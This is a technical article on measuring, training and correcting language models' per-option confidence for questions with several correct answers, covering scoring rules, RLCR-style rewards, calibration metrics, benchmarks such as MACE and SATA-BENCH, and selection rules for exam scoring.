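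> Judge each option separately. Mark it true or false and give a certainty of 1, 2 or 3. A right verdict earns 1, 2 or 3 marks. A wrong verdict earns 0, −2 or −6. Choose 1 if you are less than 67% sure of the verdict, 2 if you are 67% to 80% sure, and 3 if you are more than 80% sure.

The last sentence does the arithmetic for the model, which seems to fail at this step when it has to answer at the same time. But the sentence also makes the marks almost unnecessary, because a user could ask for a percentage for each option and convert it to a certainty level afterwards, which keeps more detail.

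### Adding a confidence penalty to the training reward

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning. The model writes several replies to a question, a program scores them, and training makes replies like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The usual score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess scores the same as a well-founded answer, and the confidence given with an answer doesn't affect the score.

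Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a penalty for the confidence. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), has the model state an answer and a confidence $q$. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R=c-(q-c)^2.$$

A right answer with 80% confidence earns 0.96, and a wrong one with the same confidence loses 0.64. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward simplifies to

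$$p-\big[(q-p)^2+p(1-p)\big]=p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

The second term is zero when the model states its true probability. The remaining term, $p^2$, grows with $p$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the squared penalty alone, a model that honestly reports its probability $p$ of being right has an expected reward of $-p(1-p)$, and it can reach the maximum of 0 by giving an answer that is certainly wrong with 0% confidence. Secondary school students can exploit some self-assessment schemes in the same way. Adding the reward for correctness removes this incentive under the squared rule but not under the logarithmic one, where an answer with a 50% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence still earns 0, which is better than giving any answer with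 up to about a 65% chance of being right.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. They removed some of the paragraphs that held the necessary facts, so that the model often couldn't be sure of the answer. Expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.03 after RLCR and 0.37 after ordinary training, while accuracy was almost the same (62.1% and 63.0%).

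Most of RLCR's improvement in calibration came from training on the rule, and a little came from the prompt, which asks the model to analyse its uncertainty before it states a number. Giving this prompt to the ordinarily trained model lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, whereas the RLCR model without the analysis had an ECE of 0.09.

### Training on several answers at once

Multi-Answer RLCR, by Puri and colleagues, extends this reward to sets of answers. The model writes $K$ different answers in one reply and a confidence for each. Let $c_i$ be 1 if answer $i$ is in the answer key and 0 if not. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average squared error of the confidences:

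$$R=\sum_{i=1}^{K}c_i-\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}(q_i-c_i)^2.$$

The best confidence for each answer is the probability that it is correct, as with any sum of proper scoring rules. The training gives no reward to a reply whose confidences total more than 1 when the question has only one correct answer, but it doesn't limit the total when there are several.

One of the published replies shows why this matters. The patient coughs up blood and has chest pain and fever, and the key lists nine possible diagnoses. The model gave pulmonary embolism 45%, pneumonia 35% and tuberculosis 20%. The last two are in the key and the first is not, so the reward is

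$$2-\frac{0.45^2+0.65^2+0.80^2}{3}=1.58.$$

If the confidences had to total 100%, the best possible reply for these three answers would be 0%, 50% and 50%, for a reward of 1.83. The model had no such limit and could have earned the full 2 with 0%, 100% and 100%, but its confidences did not total more than 100%.

The medical cases came from DDXPlus, a dataset of patient descriptions, with 25,000 cases for training. Puri and colleagues compared four versions of Qwen3-8B. For the two they trained to give a single answer, they pooled three separate replies into one set.

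| Training | Correct diagnoses per set | First answer correct | ECE, first answer | Brier score, first answer | ECE, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, correctness only | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.35 | |
| One answer, with confidence penalty | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.24 | |
| Three answers, correctness only | 0.79 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| Three answers, with confidence penalty | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

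Multi-Answer RLCR gave more correct diagnoses per set than three replies from the single-answer version (0.77 against 0.65), partly because the separate replies often repeated the same diagnosis. It also used fewer tokens (510 against 1,378). But its first answer was correct less often (0.43 against 0.55), so a doctor who reads only the top suggestion would be better off with the single-answer version. The reward doesn't depend on the order of the answers, so nothing in the training encourages the model to put its best one first.

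The model learned how often it is right on this kind of case, so its calibration errors are very low, but its confidences hardly distinguish correct diagnoses from incorrect ones. About 26% of the answers from Multi-Answer RLCR were correct (an average of 0.77 out of 3). A constant confidence of 26% would give a Brier score of 0.19, and the model scored 0.18. For the first answer, a constant 43% would score 0.25, and the model scored 0.24.

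Results on the other tasks were mixed. On HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs and one correct answer, the ECE of the first answer was higher with three answers (0.31) than with one (0.13), because the model tends to make its confidences total 1. On programming problems, where many programs can be correct, training with three answers lowered the ECE of the first answer from 0.53 to 0.37, which still reflects severe overconfidence.

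Multi-Answer RLCR has the model generate its own candidate diagnoses instead of rating a list that an examiner supplies, so the model gives no confidence for any diagnosis it leaves out. Rating a fixed list would need only a simpler reward, such as the squared error over all the options, because the model doesn't choose the answers and so can't submit a deliberately wrong one to improve its score. The logarithmic rule would also work within a limited range of confidences.

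### Training the confidence number directly

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, use the squared rule without reinforcement learning. After the model has answered, they read its probability of writing each confidence from 0 to 100. The error for each confidence, expressed as a fraction, is its squared distance from 1 if the answer was right and from 0 if it was wrong. Training reduces the average of these errors, weighted by the model's probabilities. If the answer is wrong and the model would write "90" with probability 0.7 and "40" with probability 0.3, the loss is 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.16 = 0.62, and shifting probability from "90" to "40" reduces it. Over many questions, the loss is lowest when the model always writes the number closest to its true chance of being right.

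The method worked with only 2,000 single-answer questions and one reply to each. Average ECE across five question sets fell from 0.28 to 0.11 with Llama 3.1 8B but only from 0.38 to 0.29 with Qwen2.5-7B, so the same rule doesn't guarantee the same calibration in practice.

This loss would suit a list of options well, because a program could apply it to each number in the reply and add up the results. But it requires access to token probabilities and permission to train the model, which in practice means an open model.

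### Whether trained honesty carries over

Training on a rule helps on new subjects, but much less than on the training subject. The RLCR model of Damani and colleagues averaged an ECE of 0.21 on six other question sets, compared with 0.03 on HotpotQA. Before training, the ECE on the other sets was 0.40, and ordinary training raised it to 0.46. The RLCR model also separated right from wrong answers better than the untrained model on these sets, with an AUROC of 0.68 against 0.54.

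In a later test by other researchers, the second improvement nearly vanished. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) trained several models with RLCR on mathematics and tested them on general reasoning and factual questions. For Qwen3-8B, ECE on the new subjects fell from 0.34 to 0.22 after training, but AUROC rose only from 0.65 to 0.66. For Qwen2.5-7B, ECE fell from 0.49 to 0.20 and AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.54. These models had mostly learned to state lower confidence. Their Brier scores after training, 0.26 and 0.28, are slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always stating their average accuracy as their confidence.

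Lee and Lee also found lower accuracy after RLCR. A version of Llama 8B that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's replies got 59.5% of the mathematics questions right after ordinary training and 52.1% after RLCR. Their own method has the model state a second confidence in its reasoning and adds penalties based on it. With this method, the Llama model's accuracy was 56.7%, and ECE on new subjects fell to between 0.16 and 0.19 in the three models. The training subject may also matter, since Damani and colleagues saw a smaller gain in AUROC on new subjects when they trained on mathematics instead of HotpotQA.

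There is less evidence about new reply formats. Li and colleagues trained models on percentages and then asked for "high", "medium" or "low". With these words, Llama's AUROC averaged 0.65 after training, compared with 0.57 for the untrained model and 0.67 for the trained model with percentages. They also asked the trained Llama to express its uncertainty in its own words and used GPT-4o to translate the phrases into percentages. ECE was 0.15, better than the untrained model's 0.19 but worse than the 0.11 for percentages.

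Going from one answer to several is a bigger change. When Puri and colleagues asked the single-answer RLCR model for three diagnoses in one reply, it averaged only 0.49 correct diagnoses per set, and its first answer was right 32% of the time instead of 55%. They don't report the calibration of these replies. Even after RLCR training, Damani and colleagues' model gave competing answers confidences that added up to more than 1 on unfamiliar questions.

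In the closest experiment to rating someone else's options, Li and colleagues trained Llama to rate answers written by GPT-4o. Llama's average ECE was 0.10, compared with 0.16 for GPT-4o's own confidences, so a model can learn to rate answers it didn't write. But each question came with only one proposed answer, and the great majority of the options on an exam list may be ones that no good model would propose.

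Training directly on multi-answer questions would avoid these gaps but risk tying the model's confidence to the share of correct options in the training questions. If that share is 40%, the model learns to state about 40% when it can't judge an option. On an exam where only 20% of the options are correct, it would then be overconfident by about 20 percentage points on those it can't judge. The training questions should therefore vary in how many options are correct.

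## Checking calibration and comparing the methods

To test per-option confidences, a user needs questions with answer keys and more than one measure, because uninformative confidences can score well on any single measure. The choice of measure and prompt also affects comparisons between methods, which is one reason researchers still disagree about whether stated confidence or token probability is better. No study seems to have compared all three families of methods on multi-answer questions.

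### The testing procedure

The calibration check starts with a table that has one row per option, containing the question number, the confidence, and a 1 or 0 for whether the option is correct. Refusals and unreadable replies should stay in the test, because leaving them out would inflate the scores of models that refuse the hardest questions. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a benchmark of four-option questions with one correct answer, counts each such reply as a random answer with 25% confidence. On multi-answer questions, the user could replace each missing confidence with the share of options that are correct in a separate set of questions.

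The test then has five parts:

- **Overall error.** Compute the Brier score and ECE over all options, including those the model rejected.
- **Error by number of correct options.** Compute both again for questions with one correct option, two correct options, and so on.
- **Ranking within questions.** Compute AUROC separately for each question, counting ties as half, and average the results. Questions where all or none of the options are correct have no AUROC and drop out.
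- **Totals.** Add up the confidences on each question and compare the average total with the average number of correct options.
- **Uncertainty.** Repeat the calculations on random resamples of whole questions.

The Brier score needs a baseline, such as the score from giving every option the same confidence $s$, where $s$ is the share of options that are correct. This baseline is $s(1-s)$, which is 0.24 when 40% of the options are correct. A model with a higher (worse) score would do better by giving every option the confidence $s$.

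### How poor confidences can pass

The table compares three imaginary models on questions with 15 options each, 5 of them correct. An option counts as "selected" if the model's confidence in it is above 50%. Of the options the second model gives 90% confidence, 90% are correct, but it leaves almost half of the correct options unselected. Of the options the third model gives 80% confidence, 80% are correct, as are 10% of its other options.

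| Confidences on each question | ECE, selected options | ECE, all options | Brier score | AUROC within questions | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% for all 15 | none selected | 0 | 0.222 | 0.50 | 5.0 |
| 90% for three, 2% for twelve | 0 | 0.137 | 0.166 | 0.76 | 2.9 |
| 80% for five, 10% for ten | 0 | 0 | 0.113 | 0.85 | 5.0 |

Assigning 33% to every option gives no information about which options are correct, yet it gets a better ECE than the model that finds more than half of the correct ones. That model does better on the Brier score and the ranking.

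The model that gives 90% to three options looks perfectly calibrated if the test covers only the options it selected. But it gives just 2% to each of the 12 options it rejects, and on average 2.3 of those (19%) are correct. The problem also shows up in the total, since the model's confidences add up to only 2.94, while an average of 5 options are correct.

Single-answer benchmarks often score only the selected option. *WorldReasoner* (2026), a forecasting test, does this on multiple-choice questions because it records no confidence for the other options, and it calls the result a reduced scoring rule. This loses less information when only one answer is correct, because a model that misses it must have selected a wrong option, which the test counts as an error. On a multi-answer question, a model can select only correct options but miss three others, and the score would not count those misses.

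Pooled AUROC, which ranks the options from all questions together, can also mislead. Suppose half of the questions have one correct option out of four and the other half have three. A model's confidences distinguish the two kinds of question but not the options within them, so it gives all four options 25% on the first kind and 75% on the second. Its ECE is zero, its confidences add up to the number of correct options on every question, its Brier score of 0.188 beats the baseline of 0.25, and its pooled AUROC is 0.75. Only the AUROC within questions, at 0.50, shows that the model is no better than chance at ranking correct options above incorrect ones in the same question.

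Nearly any model gets a good ECE and Brier score when the list of options is long. In the medical coding data that Henning and colleagues used, an average of 16 of the 8,930 codes apply to a hospital note, so a model that gives every code a confidence of zero has an ECE and a Brier score of about 0.002. Henning and colleagues therefore group the confidences above and below 50% separately and give every group equal weight, so that thousands of easy rejections don't outweigh the few codes the model assigns. They also compute the error for each label separately, because overconfidence on one label can cancel out underconfidence on another when labels are pooled.

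This grouping works well for labels that the model sometimes assigns. But many rare codes that the model never assigned had calibration errors near zero, because they had no confidences above 50% to check. A test on long lists therefore also needs to measure the share of correct options that the model found.

### Splitting by the number of correct options

Splitting the results by number of correct options shows where the errors are, but even a calibrated model will show gaps between its total confidence and the number of correct options in each group. In the running example with options A to D, the confidences total 1.75. That is 0.75 too high when the key is {A}, 0.25 too low when it has two members and 1.25 too low when it is {A,B,C}. These cases have probabilities of 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15, so the differences average out to zero. The model looks overconfident on questions with one correct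 option and underconfident on those with two or three because it gave its confidences without being told how many options were correct.

A gap in the split is clear evidence of miscalibration only if the prompt told the model how many options were correct. Otherwise, a better check is to group the questions by the sum of the model's confidences. Questions where the confidences add up to about 2, for example, should have about two correct options on average. This grouping depends only on the model's predictions, so a calibrated model passes the check.

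Splitting the results by the number of correct options is still useful for comparing two methods on the same questions. If one method has the lower Brier score only on questions with a single correct option, its advantage may come from a tendency to pick one answer, and could disappear on a test with more correct options per question.

### Resampling whole questions

Errors on options of the same question are rarely independent. A model that misunderstands the question may get all of its options wrong, so a thousand options provide less information than a thousand separate questions. Suppose 200 questions have five options each, and the errors on any two options of a question have a correlation of 0.3. The variance of the average error is then 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times as large as it would be for independent options, so the 1,000 options provide about as much information as 455 independent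 ones.

The bootstrap accounts for this if it resamples questions. Each resample consists of 200 questions drawn at random from the original 200, with repeats allowed, and all the options of each one. After computing every measure on 2,000 resamples, we report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results for each measure. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, resampled question numbers for the same reason, since each question appeared in several languages and with its options in several orders. To compare two methods, we use the same resamples for both and report the range of the difference.

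Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that ECE also has a bias that resampling doesn't remove. ECE averages absolute gaps, so random errors always add to it. If a model is perfectly calibrated and each group contains 100 independent options with a confidence near 50%, the average gap will still be about 0.04. An ECE of 0.04 on a small test may therefore be due to chance alone. When the options are split into parts, the ECE of each part is less reliable than the overall ECE because it is based on fewer options.

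### Why confidence can fall as accuracy rises

The largest test of confidence on questions with several correct answers is MACE, a benchmark that Wang and colleagues published in February 2026. It has 12,000 factual questions about award winners, holders of political offices, regions, numbers, rivers and languages. Each question has one, two, four or six correct answers, and the model has to name one. The researchers increased the number of correct answers without changing the type of question by widening a condition, such as the period in which someone received a prize. They applied 15 methods of estimating confidence to models from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT families.

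Accuracy rose with the number of correct answers per question, while confidence fell under nearly every method. The table shows some of the results for Llama 3.1 70B, whose accuracy rose from 48.0% to 61.7%. The last two columns show how well each method separated right answers from wrong ones, first on single-answer questions and then on an even mix of all four kinds.

| Method | Average confidence, one correct | Average confidence, six correct | AUROC, one correct | AUROC, mixed |
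|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated with the answer | 94.8% | 92.3% | 0.584 | 0.558 |
| Agreement among sampled answers | 51.3% | 35.9% | 0.802 | 0.753 |
| Token probability of the answer | 77.6% | 71.0% | 0.809 | 0.738 |
| Probability of "true" for the answer | 79.2% | 75.4% | 0.729 | 0.667 |
| The same, with other candidates shown | 88.1% | 87.8% | 0.760 | 0.711 |

Agreement among samples falls when a question has several correct answers, because the samples are split among them. If a river flows through six countries and the model names each equally often, the most common answer has only 17% of the samples, the same as if the model were guessing among six wrong countries. On the mixed set, easy questions with many correct answers therefore get lower confidence than harder questions with one, which lowers the AUROC.

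As the number of correct answers grows, agreement falls more in larger models because they have learned more of those answers. When the number rose from one to six, agreement fell by 15.4 percentage points in the 70-billion-parameter Llama and by 5.6 points in the 8-billion-parameter one. The smaller model kept repeating the few answers it had learned.

Asking the model in a second step whether an answer is true, while showing it other candidates, nearly removed the drop in confidence that occurs when more answers are correct. Agreement among samples still ranked answers better on the mixed set, so a confidence score that avoids this drop is not necessarily a good one.

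Wang and colleagues propose Semantic Confidence Aggregation, which samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning, and adds up the token probabilities of the groups above a threshold, instead of using only the most common answer. For example, if a model gives one medicine a probability of 0.50 and another 0.35, its confidence is 0.85, compared with 0.40 if it has only twenty scattered guesses with a probability of 0.02 each.

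The method needs token probabilities. When it used each answer's share of the samples instead, with no threshold, the total was always 1 and the AUROC was 0.50. With token probabilities, the AUROC on the mixed set was 0.767, compared with 0.753 for agreement among samples. This held even without the threshold or the grouping. On single-answer questions, the method performed about as well as the best existing ones.

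The method modestly improves ranking but not calibration. The sum also includes wrong answers, so a model that assigns 0.50 to a right answer and 0.45 to a wrong one would get a confidence of 0.95. The method needs token probabilities, which most of the newest commercial models don't provide.

The main limit for per-option confidence is that MACE questions are open-ended, with no list of options, and the aggregation produces one number per question instead of one per answer. When the options are listed, counting how often each one appears in complete answers prevents the answers from competing with each other.

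### Stated confidence against token probability

Earlier studies disagreed about which of these works better. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) reports that Tian and colleagues (2023) found stated confidence better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling, Ni and colleagues (2024) found token probability better on less common questions, and Xiong and colleagues found agreement among samples better than stated confidence. Those models are now old, but newer results are just as mixed.

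Part of the disagreement comes from the term "token probability", which can mean the probability of an option's letter, of the word "true" after a proposed answer, or of all the words in a written answer. The last depends on the wording and on how many other good answers exist. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) introduced stated probabilities and the probability of "true" partly because both can handle questions with several correct answers.

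*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (November 2026) tested five open models on questions without showing them the options, and found that stated confidence was better calibrated than the average token probability of the answer. The paper explains that the average reflects how fluent the wording is more than whether the answer is right. It considers letter probabilities a valid signal on multiple-choice questions, because there the model chooses a single token.

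In Grimbly, stated confidence was less well calibrated than such letter probabilities on African-language questions. Seven open models answered school and university exam questions that translators had put into 16 African languages, each with four options and one correct answer. ECE was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for letter probabilities. In English the two were about equal. Asking for a confidence sometimes changed the answer, and the two prompts led to the same option on only 73% of the African-language questions. But the difference in ECE remained on questions where both prompts gave the same answer. It was small on a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another.

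Stated confidence did better than the label's token probability in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026), where Qwen3-32B assigned one label to each text in four datasets, including film reviews and shopping results. Stated confidence had a lower ECE (0.235 versus 0.283) and a higher AUROC (0.661 versus 0.623).

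These results don't show that any one method is best overall. Letter probabilities are a strong choice when a model picks one option without reasoning, although the classification results include exceptions. After long reasoning, token probabilities often reflect only the conclusion the model has already written. There is hardly any direct evidence on the yes-or-no judgement that a multi-answer question needs for each option.

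### How the measurement can change the winner

Kim and Kang showed that the result can depend on which prompt is used to compute the token probability. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each answered questions from four datasets and stated a confidence. Kim and Kang then kept the answers, stated confidences and correctness labels fixed and computed each answer's token probability in different prompts, such as the bare question or the full prompt that had asked for the answer and a confidence.

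| Measure, average over 20 combinations of model and dataset | Stated confidence | Token probability, bare question | Token probability, original prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.433 | 0.309 | 0.308 |
| AUROC | 0.702 | 0.568 | 0.757 |

Stated confidence ranks the answers better than token probability with the bare prompt, but worse with the original prompt. For each measure, the better method changed in 8 of the 20 combinations, counting only changes too large to be chance.

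The two prompts had nearly equal average ECE, but their probabilities differed greatly. The mean token probability was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 in the original prompt, so the same answers looked underconfident in the first and overconfident in the second. The bare question gave the lower error on hard datasets, where low probabilities are closer to the actual accuracy, and the original prompt gave the lower error on easy ones.

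Most of the change came from the instruction to reply with only a short guess. That instruction removed the advantage of stated confidence in AUROC, even without a request for a confidence. This is likely because a chat model would normally answer a bare question in a full sentence, which makes a one-word answer improbable even if it is right.

The problem is smaller when the models see a list of options and reply with a letter. In that format, changing the prompt shifted the difference in AUROC by only 0.043 on average and never changed which method was better. However, the basic prompt already asked for just a letter, and ECE still shifted a lot for one of the five models, Qwen3.5-9B.

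In another of their experiments, which bears directly on rating options, the models stated their confidence in answers that the researchers supplied. Each prompt contained one answer, as when options are rated separately. On average, the models gave a correct answer only 5.6 percentage points more confidence than a plausible wrong one, and in 46% of the pairs they gave both the same number. The difference was 8.3 points when the wrong answer was one of the benchmark's own wrong options. Larger models may do better.

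Drawing a curve differently can also change how the methods rank. Merdjanovska and colleagues measured how accuracy rises as a program rejects the least confident answers. Agreement among four samples ranked first of five methods when they joined the points with straight lines, but last when they used steps. Steps are the right choice because four samples allow only a few levels of confidence, and straight lines include cut-offs between those levels that the method doesn't offer.

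Stated confidence has the same weakness. On the film reviews, Qwen3-32B used only eight different confidence values, and it gave more than half of its answers exactly 95%. Rejecting the least confident 23.6% of answers gave an accuracy of 97.9%, but the next cut-off, the first to bring accuracy above 98%, rejected 39.7%. When Merdjanovska and colleagues instead averaged over the digits the model might have written, weighted by their token probabilities, they needed to reject only 28.1% to get above 98%.

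### A fair comparison of all three families

An experiment by Henning and colleagues comes closest to a direct comparison on multi-answer data. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B assigned each news article any number of 103 topics. For each topic the model chose, the researchers either asked for its confidence or used the probability of the topic's first token. The two methods had similar errors, by the researchers' version of ECE, when the prompt included similar articles labeled with their topics. Llama's error was 7.1 points with stated confidence and 7.6 with token probability, and Qwen's was 8.7 and 7.4. Without these examples, the errors were 22 to 30 points, so including examples mattered far more than the choice of method.

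That experiment had no allocation format, and the models rated only the topics they had chosen. In its review of ways to get probabilities from language models, *CLSGen* (2026) also describes tasks with several labels as largely unexplored.

A fair comparison would use the same fixed lists of options for every method and require a confidence for each option. This avoids a problem faced by Kim and Kang, who had to make sure that both scores referred to the same written answer. The number of correct options should vary from none to all, and the prompts should not reveal it. Open models would have to be the main subjects, because they provide token probabilities. The table lists the methods to include and the number of replies each needs for a question with eight options.

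| Method | Replies | Confidence in an option |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages for all options in one reply | 1 | the stated percentage |
| A separate true-or-false question for each option | 8 | probability of "true", divided by that of "true" or "false" |
| Complete answer, repeated | 20 | share of replies that include the option |
| 100 points divided among the options | 1 | points, converted with a rule fitted on other questions |
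| 100 points divided between "correct" and "incorrect" for each option | 1 | points for "correct", divided by 100 |

When the model divides points among the options, its confidences total 1, which is too low when several options are correct. Scoring them without conversion would therefore bias the comparison against this format. The conversion can be fitted on separate questions, but then every other method should get a correction fitted on the same questions, and the report should show the results before and after. A second round could tell the model how many options are correct, which makes the conversion simple. All the methods would need that information, since it helps any of them.

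The methods also differ in how much compute they use. An estimate based on twenty replies should therefore be compared with the average of twenty stated percentages as well as with a single one. In the classification study by Merdjanovska and colleagues, averaging four stated confidences raised AUROC from 0.661 to 0.678 but took four times as much compute. The model should be allowed the same amount of reasoning under every method, except that testing token probabilities fairly requires a separate round without reasoning.

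When two methods are close, the way unreadable replies are scored can change which one comes out ahead. In Grimbly's study, the prompt that asked for a confidence was slightly more accurate than the other prompt in the African languages on questions where both got a readable reply, but less accurate when unreadable replies counted as wrong. The comparison should therefore handle unreadable replies by the same rule for every method and report how many there were.

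The number of questions needed depends on how much the difference between the methods varies from one question to the next. If the difference in Brier score between two methods has a standard deviation of 0.15 across questions, 400 questions give a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.015 around the average difference. An average difference of 0.03 would then be clear, but one of 0.01 would need about 900 questions for the interval to exclude zero.

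## Correcting the confidences and choosing which options to select

If a model's "95%" options are correct only 80% of the time, the user can lower the 95% to 80% before acting on it. Deciding which options to select is a separate step, and the best choice depends on the scoring. With the same confidences, the best set of options can differ between an exam that requires an exact match and one that scores each option separately.

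### Fitting a correction curve

A correction needs held-out questions, meaning questions with answer keys that the user keeps apart from the final test. The user compares each reported confidence with how often such options were correct, fits a curve, and reads corrected confidences for new questions off that curve. The logistic curve is a common choice. It works with log odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. If $q$ is the reported confidence and $\hat p$ the corrected one, then

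$$\ln\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}=a+b\,\ln\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

A $b$ below 1 pulls extreme confidences towards the middle, and $a$ moves all of them up or down.

Suppose a model gave 95% to 200 held-out options, of which 160 (80%) were correct, and 5% to another 300, of which 45 (15%) were correct. The log odds of 95% and 80% are 2.94 and 1.39, and those of 5% and 15% are −2.94 and −1.73. The curve should therefore satisfy

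$$a+2.94\,b=1.39,\qquad a-2.94\,b=-1.73,$$

which gives $a=-0.17$ and $b=0.53$. It also corrects values that the model didn't use on the held-out questions:

| Reported | 5% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 15% | 35% | 46% | 57% | 73% | 80% | 91% |

On these 500 options, the correction lowers the Brier score from 0.1555 to 0.1405. It also means that a user who selects every option that is more likely correct than not should require a reported confidence of at least 58%, rather than just over 50%.

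Real models report many different values, and no logistic curve passes through all the observed frequencies, so software chooses the $a$ and $b$ that give the held-out options the best total score under the logarithmic rule. Reported values of 0% and 100% have infinite log odds, so the user must first replace them, for example with 1% and 99%. With several thousand options, a more flexible method such as isotonic regression can capture shapes that the logistic curve misses. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, and with only a few hundred options it mostly fits noise.

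All the options of a question should go together into either the fitting data or the test data. Otherwise, related errors on those options can make the curve look better than it is.

A rising curve can't improve the ranking of the options. If a model gives 95% to three options and only two are correct, the curve might lower all three to 80%, but the user still can't tell which one is wrong. If the confidences are unrelated to correctness, the fitted curve is nearly flat and gives every option about the same confidence, equal to the overall share of options that are correct.

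### When one curve is enough

A single correction curve works for all options if those reported with the same confidence are correct about equally often on every kind of question. To check this, the user can group the held-out questions by a feature known before grading, such as the subject, the length of the list or the total of the model's confidences. For example, a single curve is enough if options reported at 80% are correct about 60% of the time in every group.

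Correcting confidences with a single curve fails when the reply format makes the numbers depend on how many options are correct. When a model divides 100 points among the options, 33 points for each of three options can mean that all three are certainly correct, or that only one is correct and each is equally likely to be it. If each case makes up half of the questions, the curve maps 33 points to 67%, the average of 100% and 33%, which is off by about 33 percentage points on every question.

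Agreement among repeated answers has a similar problem. On the open questions of Wang and colleagues, it falls as the number of correct answers rises. For Llama 3.1 70B, a correction curve fitted on questions with one correct answer would hardly change the average confidence, leaving it about 26 points too low on questions with six. Adding the same amount to every confidence to make the average right over an even mix of all their questions would leave confidence about 15 points too high on single-answer questions and about 14 points too low on six-answer ones.

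Separate curves can help, but only if the user can tell which group a question belongs to before seeing the answer key. The user can't group questions by the number of correct options unless the examiner announces it, but can group them by the total of the model's confidences. The user can also add this total to the logistic formula as another term. Using the total doesn't help for the model that divides 100 points among the options, because its total is always 100.

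Tags with a fixed meaning, such as "threat" or "hate speech", can each have their own curve. A moderation system may be overconfident about threats and underconfident about hate speech, and a shared curve would average the two errors. However, a separate curve for a rare tag with only five correct examples would mostly fit noise. One compromise is to share $b$ across all tags and fit only $a$ for each one.

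### The best selection depends on the scoring

In the running example with options A to D, the model gives probability 0.40 to the key {A}, 0.30 to {A,B}, 0.15 to {B,C} and 0.15 to {A,B,C}. The table shows the expected score for selecting each of three sets, assuming these probabilities are well calibrated. The Jaccard index measures the overlap between the selection and the key as the number of options in both divided by the number in at least one.

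| Selected set | Exact match | Share of options judged correctly | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| {A,B} | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| {A,B,C} | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.58 |

For {A,B}, the expected Jaccard index is 0.40 × 1/2 + 0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 1/3 + 0.15 × 2/3 = 0.65. Exact match favours {A}, while the other two scores favour {A,B}.

When the score adds up over the options, per-option confidences are all the user needs. If every wrong verdict costs the same, the best rule is to select each option above 50%. With unequal costs the cut-off moves. Let selecting a wrong option cost $w$ and missing a correct one cost $m$. Selecting an option with confidence $p$ has an expected cost of $(1-p)w$, and leaving it out has an expected cost of $pm$, so selecting is better when

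$$p>\frac{w}{w+m}.$$

If missing a threat is nine times as bad as a false alarm, a moderator should see every post with a confidence above 10%.

Exact match also depends on which options tend to be correct together. A user who has only the four confidences, 0.85, 0.60, 0.30 and 0, might treat the options as independent and multiply their probabilities. This gives 0.85 × 0.60 × 0.70 × 1 = 0.357 for {A,B} and 0.238 for {A}. The user would therefore choose {A,B}, which is right 30% of the time, even though {A} is right 40% of the time. This happens because the cases where B is correct are split among three keys, while the cases where B is wrong all have the key {A}.

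If the options are independent, selecting every option above 50% maximises the chance of an exact match, because it makes each factor in the product as large as possible. The 50% rule is therefore a fair default for questions whose options are unrelated facts. It is riskier when options overlap in meaning or exclude each other, or when a single misunderstanding would affect several of them. Correcting the per-option confidences doesn't help in this example, because they are already right.

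Sampling complete answers repeatedly provides the missing information. The user treats each sampled set as a possible answer key, scores every candidate selection against all of them, and keeps the one with the best average. The same samples can be used with any scoring rule, though the best selection may differ. With twenty replies in the example's proportions, {A} exactly matches eight and {A,B} matches six, but {A,B} has the better average Jaccard index.

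Twenty replies are few for this purpose. If the model's true probabilities are 0.40 for {A} and 0.30 for {A,B}, there is about a one in four chance that {A,B} will appear more often.

### Exact match on SATA-BENCH

SATA-BENCH, the benchmark of Xu and colleagues, has 1,604 "select all that apply" questions on reading comprehension, toxicity, news, biomedicine, law and events in biotechnology. The best of 27 models got an exact match on 41.8% of the questions, compared with 17.9% for non-expert workers who could search the web but not use AI. The newest model tested came out in April 2025, so the result is weak evidence of what the strongest models of late 2026 can do.

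The models tended to select too few options, and more so as the number of correct options grew. The average shortfall was 1.71 options in biomedicine and 1.00 in law, but only 0.09 in news and 0.05 in toxicity. Neither worked examples nor an instruction to consider each option individually helped much.

Giving the model the number of correct options for each question raised exact match by about 21 percentage points, but giving it only the benchmark average of 3.63 made the results worse. Xu and colleagues conclude that models can often identify individual correct options but not how many there are.

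The gain is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it seems, because even a perfectly calibrated model would benefit from knowing the count. In the running example, the best selection without the count is right 40% of the time. With the count, the model would select {A} if the count is one, {A,B} if it is two and {A,B,C} if it is three. The selections for one and three are certain to be right. The selection for two is right two times out of three, because {A,B} has probability 0.30 and {B,C} has 0.15. Exact match rises to 0.40 + 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.85 without the model learning anything else about the options.

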